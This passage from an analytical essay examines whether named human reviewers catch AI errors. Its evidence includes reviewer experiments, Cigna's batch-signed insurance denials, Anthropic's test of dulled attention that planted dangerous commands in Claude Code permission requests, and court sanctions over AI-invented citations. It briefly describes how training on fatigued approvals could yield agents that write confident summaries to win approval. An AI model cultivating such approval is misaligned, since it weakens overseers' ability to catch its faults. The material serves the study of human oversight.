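The strongest contrary evidence comes from a Stanford experiment on default judgments, which American courts can give creditors when someone sued over a debt does not respond. The court must first check that the paperwork meets the law's requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students to do this check and gave each of them 12 real cases from Los Angeles, with up to ten minutes per case. The files averaged about 55 pages. The researchers randomly assigned students to work alone or with an AI assistant that judged every requirement and quoted the passages it relied on.

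Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. They gained most where the evidence was scattered. For example, accuracy on whether sworn evidence supported the balance of the debt rose from 86% to 95%. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the gains from its good advice outweighed these losses.

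A check before release matters most for stopping bad cases, and average accuracy can hide whether the reviewer stops them. Eleven of the reviews involved a claim that the court should have thrown out. Unaided students rejected eight of these and assisted students nine, which is no real difference. The difference was clearer in the 18 reviews where the creditor had asked for too much money, with unaided students objecting in 11 and assisted students in 17.

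These students did much better than the doctors in Pakistan partly because they saw less bad advice. No errors were planted in the assistant's output, and it was right at least 87% of the time on every requirement. More importantly, the students could check it. The assistant's software discarded any quotation it could not find in the original file, and a student could click through to the page and see whether the last payment really was in December 2022. Doctors have no page where they can look up the correct diagnosis. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they could produce one. Matthias's objection to naming a human expert depends on the same ratio of verification time to production time.

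The students also worked in better conditions than the court's own staff, who have about four minutes a case and no standard checklist. Even the unaided students rejected more bad claims than the court had. Nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain at four minutes a case. Less time might make the assistant more valuable, or might leave staff no time to open the quotations.

### What to put in front of the reviewer

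If a reviewer's performance depends on what she sees, an operator can improve or worsen it by changing what she is shown. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who had different kinds of AI help with raters who had none. When the model was wrong, raters did worst if they saw its judgment along with evidence and reasoning. Their odds of giving the correct label fell by more than half. Raters who saw evidence or reasoning without the model's judgment did not do significantly worse than unaided raters.

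These statistics only loosely support a rule of showing the evidence and hiding the verdict. Raters who saw a bare judgment did not do significantly worse either. The coefficient for judgments shown with a confidence score was −0.356, which counted as significant, while the largest non-significant coefficient was −0.343. There is firmer support for the finding that a well-argued wrong answer misleads people, though even that is not universal. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding AI-written analysis made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending.

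*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind for which a company would want to call in a human. The model got 76 of them wrong. Seeing its two leading answers helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this pattern.

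Another remedy is to make the reviewer commit to a judgment before she sees the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that make people think before they can accept advice and that have had some success in experiments. A doctor can write down a diagnosis in a minute, but the approach is much less practical for an agent's output, since a reviewer who wanted her own version of a 20-page report would have to write 20 pages. She could still answer a few factual questions from the source documents, such as when a contract ends and who can terminate it. Comparing her answers with the agent's would catch errors such as a wrong date, but it would not show her that the report had left out an argument.

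### When it pays to check

Laziness may not fully explain these results. Alberdi et al. (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes and lead them to choose training and new procedures that don't address all of them. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) use simple algebra to argue that even someone who knows exactly how reliable the machine is may sensibly accept its answer when her own would be better.

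Let P(AI) be the chance that the machine is right and P(H) the chance that the person is right if she works it out herself, which costs her an effort λ. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong. Working it out raises her chance of being right by P(H) − P(AI), and each unit of that chance is worth γ + β to her. So she accepts the machine's answer whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β).

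The last term is the bias. It shrinks as the stakes rise, and disappears only if checking costs nothing.

Suppose a proper check takes £2 worth of a named person's time and catches 80% of faults. If 10% of the agent's outputs are faulty, the check raises the share of correct outputs from 90% to 98%, and it is worth her while if each fault would cost her more than £25. If the agent improves so that only 2% of outputs are faulty, the check raises the correct share from 98% to 99.6%, and it is worth her while only if each fault would cost her more than £125.

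Those are expected costs, so if only one fault in 50 leads to a claim, the penalty has to be 50 times as high, or £6,250. It might have to be much higher in a country with as few press cases as Sweden.

Holstein and colleagues also tested whether paying people differently would reduce over-reliance on the AI. They had 180 people classify 30 distorted photographs with an AI's advice and a five-minute limit. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus another 3p for any image they classified correctly without taking the advice. The third also earned 3p, plus 6p for working alone on images where the AI's confidence was low. The third group's targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved results, but the second group's flat bonus led people to chase it at the expense of accuracy. A company that rewarded its named person for every output she rejected could expect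 a similar problem.

Participants in this experiment could earn at most £1.80, and no one could lose money, a licence or their liberty. The experiment that a legislator would want, in which half of the reviewers face ruin, would be unethical. The formula implies that a serious personal penalty would make people check more, and nothing in these studies contradicts that. But a frightened reviewer can also protect herself by rejecting good work. Real penalties also change who does the checking, because a company picks its named person and she decides whether to accept, whereas experimenters assign people to conditions at random.

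The other gap is that Skitka's students spent little more than an hour on the trials, while a responsible editor may hold the post for ten years. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

### Three hundred outputs a day

Suppose an agent produces 300 outputs a day, of which 2%, or six, are faulty. A reviewer who catches 80% of the faulty outputs misses an average of 1.2 a day, while one who catches 40% misses 3.6. Over a working year of 220 days, the better reviewer misses 264 and the worse one misses 792.

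A reviewer's catch rate depends on how long she has for each output. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, 300 outputs leave her 96 seconds for each. The table shows what happens as the volume grows. Its catch rates are invented, though the lowest is not far below what testers managed in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

| Outputs a day | Time for each | Faulty outputs | Share caught | Faults missed |
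|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 minutes | 1.2 | 80% | 0.24 |
| 300 | 96 seconds | 6 | 40% | 3.6 |
| 1,200 | 24 seconds | 24 | 10% | 21.6 |

The volume rises 20-fold and the number of missed faults rises 90-fold. People will differ in how they cope. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues on decisions under time pressure, in which people who tended to over-rely on AI used the various kinds of help differently from people who did not.

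Faults can also be harder to catch when they are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search for objects in a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The searchers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In most of the experiments on AI advice, the machine was wrong far more than 2% of the time. In Skitka's first study, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. Frequent errors make people more wary, so reviewers may well catch a smaller share of a good agent's faults than these experiments suggest.

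Suppose the agent improves until only 0.5% of its 300 daily outputs are faulty, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80% to 40% as a result. She now misses 0.9 faults a day instead of 1.2, so the public is a little better off. But in the same eight hours of reading she stops only 0.6 faults, down from 4.8, so her employer will be tempted to have her review four agents instead of one.

Because real weapons are rare, airports add images of fake ones to the X-rays that screeners check. The operator of an AI agent could similarly add a dozen known faults to each day's review queue and remove them before release. This would keep the reviewer alert. After a month, the results would give her employer a fairly good measure of how many faults she catches, and would give a court stronger evidence than her signature.

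She could also read only the 30 outputs that software flags as riskiest. She would then have 16 minutes for each and might catch 80% of the faults among them. If those 30 contain four of the day's six faults, she catches 3.2 on average and misses 2.8, which is better than the 3.6 she would miss by skimming all 300 at a 40% catch rate. If they contain only two, she misses 4.4. Reading selectively is better only if the software's selection includes more than half of the faults, and 30 outputs chosen at random would contain, on average, fewer than one.

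## Approval at high volume in insurance and software

Unlike experiments, workplace records cover people doing their own jobs for months or years, but they rarely show which approved decisions were wrong. Two sets of records are unusually detailed, one on doctors who signed denials for an American health insurer and the other on programmers whose AI agents ask permission before acting.

### Denials signed in batches

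In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his bones hurt. It confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that a Cigna medical director had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

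At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 78 doctors over the two months.

Cigna's PxDx software is much simpler than an AI agent. It compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. It pays matching claims automatically and sends mismatches to one of the company's medical directors. According to former employees, these doctors signed the denials electronically in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

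The PxDx system made small claims worth denying. Denying a claim had previously required a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay for a small test. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and it did so after estimating that it would turn down 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost $3.6 million, more than the denials would have saved.

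Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. They were in a similar position to the hypothetical employee in the previous section, who is legally responsible for accuracy while her manager measures her speed.

Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

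Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of successful appeals is weak evidence of how many denials were wrong. If 200 of every 1,000 denials were wrong and 50 patients appealed, at least 150 wrong denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

### What Cigna says its doctors do

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to pay routine claims faster, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so a denial affects payment rather than care. One of the reporters, Maya Miller, agreed in an interview with OPB that PxDx automatically approves claims that match the list, but she was concerned about the claims that don't match.

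Cigna gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides submitted to the court. The company says there that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approve the denial if they agree. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to help determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

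The check could be weak even if Cigna's account is true. If a policy never covers a test for a certain diagnosis code, a doctor can confirm the mismatch at a glance, and the software was probably right. But a doctor who sees little more than the software used can seldom find a reason to disagree with it. A doctor is required because some patients have histories, recorded in their files, that justify an unusual test.

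### Lawsuits against the company

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) because, as Courthouse News explains, they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients also lost their other claims. Cigna testified that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had received none, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary.

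The rest of the case went ahead. The patients allege that Cigna broke California law and breached its duties to plan members, who had been promised a decision by a medical director. California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions. The court had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, and on that basis it held that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. Drozd wrote, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that reading the plan to let a medical director merely "push[] the button" conflicts with its plain language.

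By August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that its witnesses were giving testimony, which would be shared with a parallel suit in Connecticut. The patients' lawyers proposed to ask in October for permission to represent everyone affected, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. More than three years after the lawsuit began, no court had decided how long the doctors' review really took or whether it was lawful.

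The named defendants are all Cigna companies. There appears to be no public record of a court or medical board sanctioning any doctor for signing PxDx denials. The legal risk has so far fallen on the company that designed the system, although Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone might suggest that the doctors would take the blame. Placing the risk on the company seems fair, given how little the doctors could see. It also means that the signature on van Terheyden's letter gave him little more than a name. The doctor's scorecard gave her a reason to take less care, and no apparent legal risk offset it.

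### Laws that require a doctor's own decision

California has since passed a more detailed rule, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It bars insurers' software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a physician or other competent professional to decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An Arizona law passed in 2025 and in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. NFP, an insurance broker, noted after the Cigna ruling that several other state legislatures were considering limits on insurers' use of AI.

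No study appears to have measured whether these laws have lengthened reviews or reduced wrong denials. California's older rule is a reason for caution, because it was in force while Cigna's doctors were signing in batches. It specified who had to decide but not what they had to read. The newer laws are better in this respect, though a regulator would still need records of which files the doctor opened. They also don't cover many employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law exempts those employers from state insurance rules.

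Review requirements could reduce denials by making them more expensive, even if doctors rarely disagree with the software. If a proper review cost $200, an invented figure, Cigna would have spent less by paying for most nerve tests than by reviewing them. A patient benefits equally whether the insurer decides not to attempt a denial or a careful doctor stops it. But some of those tests would be unnecessary, and everyone insured would share the cost.

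### Programmers who click "approve"

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from an earlier figure of 93%, which Resilient Cyber discusses. Refusals fell from 7% to 3%. The change could mean that users were checking less, that the agent was making better requests, or that newer users were giving it easier work.

Anthropic favours the first explanation. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To test this, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of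 the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the classifier missed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If they refused ordinary requests about as often as real users do, roughly 3% of the time, by the end they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

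This is strong evidence that repeated approval dulls attention, but the exact figure may not apply to real work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. Programmers usually care more about their own projects. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier decided. The users weren't randomly assigned to either method, and an AI model graded the harm, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

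### Approving each step or watching for trouble

As the first section described, experienced users more often let the agent run without approving its actions, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work before it stops). Anthropic favors the interpretation that these users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Another interpretation is that they get tired of checking and give up.

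The reasons people interrupt give this second reading some support. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, which is hard to do without following its work. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. An AI model categorized the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

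The Decoder is more sceptical, observing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. A user who interrupts the other 9% could be stopping the agent less often than an inattentive approver would. Suppose someone is asked to approve each step and refuses 3% of requests at random. She will refuse at least one request in about 9% of turns if each turn contains three requests, and in about 26% if each contains ten.

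The published figures also group users by experience rather than by whether they had automatic approval switched on, so the users who interrupt the agent may not be the ones who use automatic approval.

People seem to supervise agents less when the work is more complex. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the simplest actions that customers' agents took through its programming interface, but in only 67% of the most complex. Complex jobs have more steps, so approving every step takes longer, and these jobs may come from more experienced users. Some customers may also check the finished work where Anthropic can't see it.

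In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Finding out whether users are watching requires comparing when they interrupt with when the agent makes mistakes. If an agent goes wrong in ten turns out of 100 and its user interrupts nine turns, she is supervising it well if eight of those nine are faulty, but doing no better than chance if only one is.

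### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, as agents are now designed, neither approving their actions nor watching them will work for long, because "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while judging plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than she can read them. As the agent takes over the work, she also loses the practice she needs to notice its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators become less prepared for the rare failure as the machine improves.

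A further risk is specific to AI models, which developers often train on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident summary, training on those approvals could produce agents that write more confident summaries, which tired users would approve even more readily.

Their position paper reports no measurements of its own. Some of the evidence it cites is close to the subject, such as a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The first assumption matters for Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of plans, because studying a plan carefully protects the user only if the agent follows it. Other evidence is less relevant, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which supports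 the claim about fatigue but not the claim that people lose skill over months.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users have changed how they supervise the agent, though nobody yet knows whether they now catch more of its mistakes or fewer.

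Many of the paper's recommendations apply to any named person. It proposes breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and separating the reviewer's role from that of anyone who benefits from approval. It also recommends that employers track how long reviews take, how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. The paper acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that a measure can stop working once it becomes a target. Cigna's scorecards also recorded speed, and such a record can push reviewers to hurry as easily as it can reveal that they are hurrying.

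### Reviewing the finished code

Approving a command is different from accepting the code that results. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar and colleagues (2024) recorded 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. The programmers spent more than a fifth of their time thinking about or checking its suggestions. They sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it, so a record of acceptances would make them look more careless than they were.

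In shared projects, a second person usually decides whether to accept a change. Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 changes that developers had made with Claude Code and submitted to 157 open-source projects. The projects accepted 83.8% of them. Of those accepted, 54.9% went in as submitted and the rest after revision.

Revisions are better evidence of review than approvals are, because somebody usually has to read a change to know what needs fixing. These projects look very different from the batches at Cigna, because the reviewers could see the whole change, would have to work with the code afterwards, and had no employer counting how many changes they cleared in an hour. But the study doesn't show how many faults got through, and a maintainer may reject a change for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as not wanting the feature.

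### What an approval rate can show

A reviewer who approves 97% of requests may be excellent or useless. The table shows three invented reviewers who each handle 1,000 requests and refuse 30.

| Reviewer | Faulty requests | Faulty ones refused | Sound ones refused | Approval rate | Faults approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Inattentive, with a poor agent | 200 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 170 |
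| Refusing at random, with a good agent | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 29 |

If q is the share of requests that are faulty, c the share of faulty requests that the reviewer refuses, and f the share of sound requests that she refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − qc − (1 − q)f.

The approval rate depends on three unknowns, so it is not enough on its own to determine the catch rate, c. A falling approval rate could mean that the reviewer has become more careful or that the agent has got worse.

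Time per case can sometimes show that a doctor did not examine a claim, but it cannot show that she did. If a doctor really spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, she did not examine it, whether or not the denial was right. A doctor who spent ten minutes may have examined the claim or may just have left it open on her screen. An average can also mislead, since a doctor could study a few difficult claims closely and sign the rest unread.

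Measuring the catch rate requires requests that someone else knows to be faulty. An employer can plant them, as Anthropic did, but planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The employer should also count how often the reviewer refuses sound requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every fault. An employer can instead have independent experts re-examine a random sample of real decisions, including refusals.

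Other doctors could check PxDx by reading the patients' files for 300 randomly chosen signed denials. If the reviewers found no wrong denials, the true error rate would probably be below 1%, and Cigna could reasonably say that the unread denials had done little harm. If they found 60, about 60,000 of the 300,000 would be wrong. Calculating the signing doctors' catch rate would also require the number of wrong denials they had refused to sign, which ProPublica's figures don't include because they count only the denials that went through. If the signing doctors had stopped 3,000, they would have caught 3,000 of 63,000, or just under 5%.

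Reading the 300 files at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, as long as Cigna's doctors spent on all 300,000 if the figure of 1.2 seconds per file is right.

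## Lawyers who sign filings written by AI

A lawyer must sign a court filing, and the lawyer on the other side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes in it, so it gets the independent examination that most of Cigna's denials never got. Since 2023, courts around the world have written more than 2,000 decisions about citations that AI tools invented or misused, which makes filings the largest test so far of holding a named person responsible for AI-written text.

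### What the signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one of a party's lawyers to sign every pleading, motion and other paper. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) explains that signers certify three things to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The paper has no improper purpose such as delay, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and its factual claims are supported by evidence or probably will be. Citing an invented precedent as existing law violates the certification about legal arguments.

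A lawyer who signs a filing can let a colleague or an AI agent do the research, but she remains responsible for it. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that a lawyer's signature means she has applied her own judgment.

Liability under Rule 11 depends on fault, so the court asks what a reasonable lawyer would have checked at the time. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to correct or withdraw the paper. A judge who raises the matter herself doesn't give the lawyer this time, so some courts, including the federal appeals court that covers New York, require bad faith in those cases. In those courts, a lawyer who was only careless may escape a Rule 11 penalty unless the opponent asks for one.

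The wording of the promise has greatly affected how often courts enforce it. Before 1983 the rule, read literally, required the signer only to read the paper and believe there was good ground for it. The 1983 version added the duty to inquire, and a committee later counted more than 1,000 reported decisions under it, compared with 11 under the old one. A 1993 amendment made sanctions optional and introduced the grace period.

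The 1993 amendment also extended sanctions to law firms. The Supreme Court had read the earlier rule as covering only the individual who signed. A court can now sanction any lawyer, firm or party responsible for a violation, and must normally hold a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. Managers have separate ethical duties. According to the American Bar Association's opinion on generative AI, as quoted by the legal data company Vaquill, they must set clear policies on its use.

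A court can fine the lawyer, make her pay the other side's legal fees or dismiss the case, but the sanction should be no harsher than needed to deter her and others from doing the same.

### Mata and Ayinde

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, heard in New York. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, the passenger's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge found bad faith, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

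England's leading decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court of Justice held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make their colleagues comply, and said that in future cases it would ask whether they had.

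Mr Ayinde sued a London council for temporary housing. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. The council's solicitor could not find them and wrote to the law centre that had hired the barrister. The centre, a charity, did not normally check barristers' citations. It sent a reply that the barrister had drafted, which called the errors "cosmetic". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

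She denied using AI tools for her research. The High Court thought that she had either included fake cases deliberately or lied in her denial, and that both would be contempt of court. But it decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because such proceedings could not have dealt with possible failings by the people who trained and supervised her. The court referred her and the solicitor who ran the law centre to their regulators.

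A paralegal had sent the "cosmetic" email, and from the documents she appeared to have written it. The High Court cleared her completely after it saw internal emails and notes of her calls, which showed that she had followed instructions throughout. Without those records, she might have been partly blamed for a reply she had no power to change.

### A solicitor who relied on his client's research

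The High Court decided a second case in the same judgment. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and a related company for £89.4 million. In April 2025, Mrs Justice Dias gave the defendants more time to file evidence, and Al-Haroun applied to set her order aside. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, each filed a witness statement that cited many legal authorities.

Al-Haroun had done the research himself, using public AI tools, legal search engines and other websites. He said he had complete confidence in the results. Hussain relied on the research without verifying it. A barrister also saw the documents and advised against the application but, according to Hussain's lawyer, did not mention that any citations were fake.

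Dias dismissed the application. One of the court's judicial assistants checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist, including one that bore Dias's name. Many of the real cases did not contain the passages quoted from them or had nothing to do with the subject.

Hussain had nearly everything a named person needs. He could have refused to file the statements, he had the training to check them, and his licence was at stake. Looking up 45 citations at two minutes each would have taken him an hour and a half. But he didn't suspect anything, and the threat of punishment gives a person little reason to check a document he already believes is correct.

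The High Court accepted that neither man had meant to mislead. It found no contempt, because carelessness is not enough, but it called Hussain's conduct "a lamentable failure" and referred him to the solicitors' regulator. He had already reported himself and stopped handling litigation. His client's errors did not excuse him, because checking the law was the solicitor's job.

An American court went further in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery in Oregon. According to Vaquill, the court thought the client had probably used AI to draft the briefs, and nobody offered another explanation. Rule 11 does not allow a court to fine a client for bad legal arguments if she has a lawyer. The court fined one of her lawyers $500 for each of 15 nonexistent cases and $1,000 for each of eight invented quotations, a total of $15,500. It also ordered him to pay 85% of the other side's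 $94,704 in legal fees and a second lawyer to pay the remaining 15%. Together the lawyers owed $110,204. The court dismissed the client's claims, partly because of her share of the responsibility.

This seems to me better than holding only the signers responsible. They paid, but the person who had probably used the AI also lost something, so clients have a reason not to give their lawyers unchecked text.

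Lawyers also sign filings that other lawyers wrote. Firms from outside a state often need local counsel to file for them, and Richmond notes that Rule 11 makes no exception for such lawyers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for it. Leniency towards an honest lawyer is understandable, but it also gives lawyers less reason to read what they sign.

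### The record in late 2026

Charlotin's database lists cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. In some of these cases, the court only issued a warning. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database listed about 712 cases in December 2025. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) put the total at 2,203 on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 cases from that year.

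Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted on 12 October, 885 involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Most penalties are modest. Only 158 of the 587 entries for lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments is $3,000. Professional sanctions appear in 116 entries. A few cases account for most of the money. ComplexDiscovery put American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000 or more, nearly all of it from *Couvrette* and a $30,000 fine by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. The true total was somewhat higher, because ComplexDiscovery counted only $250 for February, and another appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 that month.

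*Couvrette* resulted in the largest American penalty involving lawyers in the database, and the judge called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a Florida case led to an award of more than $85,000 in legal fees.

Courts have suspended some lawyers from practice. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended a lawyer from its courts for six months, and the Board of Immigration Appeals, in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026), extended the suspension to the immigration courts. In November, Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer over four invented cases and other misconduct (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

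These suspensions were largely for dishonesty. The lawyer suspended by the Ninth Circuit had made false statements about his use of AI, and the Ohio lawyer had been dishonest about the invented cases. Mach (2026) reported in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license* that a Canadian tribunal suspended a lawyer in July after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT. The Ninth Circuit said that a prompt admission and apology might have earned a lighter sanction. A lawyer who files unchecked text and admits it when caught usually pays a few thousand dollars or nothing, so the risk of suspension gives lawyers more reason to be honest afterwards than to check beforehand.

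### Whether sanctions deter

Cases in which United States courts catch lawyers filing AI errors are on course to reach about 460 in 2026, more than twice the number in 2025, despite three years of publicity. The count can rise even when a smaller share of AI-drafted briefs contain errors, because more lawyers may be using AI or courts may be catching more of the errors. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-drafted briefs in one year, 2% contain an invented citation, and courts catch a tenth of those, which makes 200 cases. The next year lawyers file 400,000, 1% contain an invented citation, and courts catch 12% of those. That makes 480 cases, although the share of briefs with invented citations has halved.

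Charlotin warns that the database does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. No study appears to have measured what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented authorities, or whether that share has changed.

A rough comparison suggests that lawyers make these errors less often than people who represent themselves. Lawyers probably write most of the papers that cite cases, yet they account for only 39% of the American entries. Their licences may be one reason. But lawyers also have legal databases and training, while people without lawyers often don't know that AI can invent a case, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?*.

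If the threat to lawyers were becoming more effective, their share of incidents should also be falling. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker's figures from April 2026, which show lawyers involved in 509 of 1,345 incidents, or 38%. There is no sign of a fall, but this is weak evidence because the two counts may not cover the same countries.

Courts have not been satisfied with the results. Judges moved to heavier sanctions after finding that lighter ones did not deter, according to Liu and colleagues, who describe sanctions as "reactive and unevenly applied". The High Court said in *Ayinde* that guidance alone was insufficient.

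The usual fine is also too small to give lawyers a financial reason to do much checking. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour worth $300 to the lawyer. If an unchecked brief has a 4% chance of containing a fake citation, and one fake in four leads to a sanction, skipping the check carries a 1% risk of a sanction. With a sanction of $3,000, that risk costs her $30 on average. Checking saves her money only if being caught would cost her more than $30,000. A six-month suspension would cost a lawyer who earns $200,000 a year about $100,000, but few lawyers who admit the error quickly can expect to be suspended.

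Lawyers do not always check a filing properly, even after a direct warning. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose law clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

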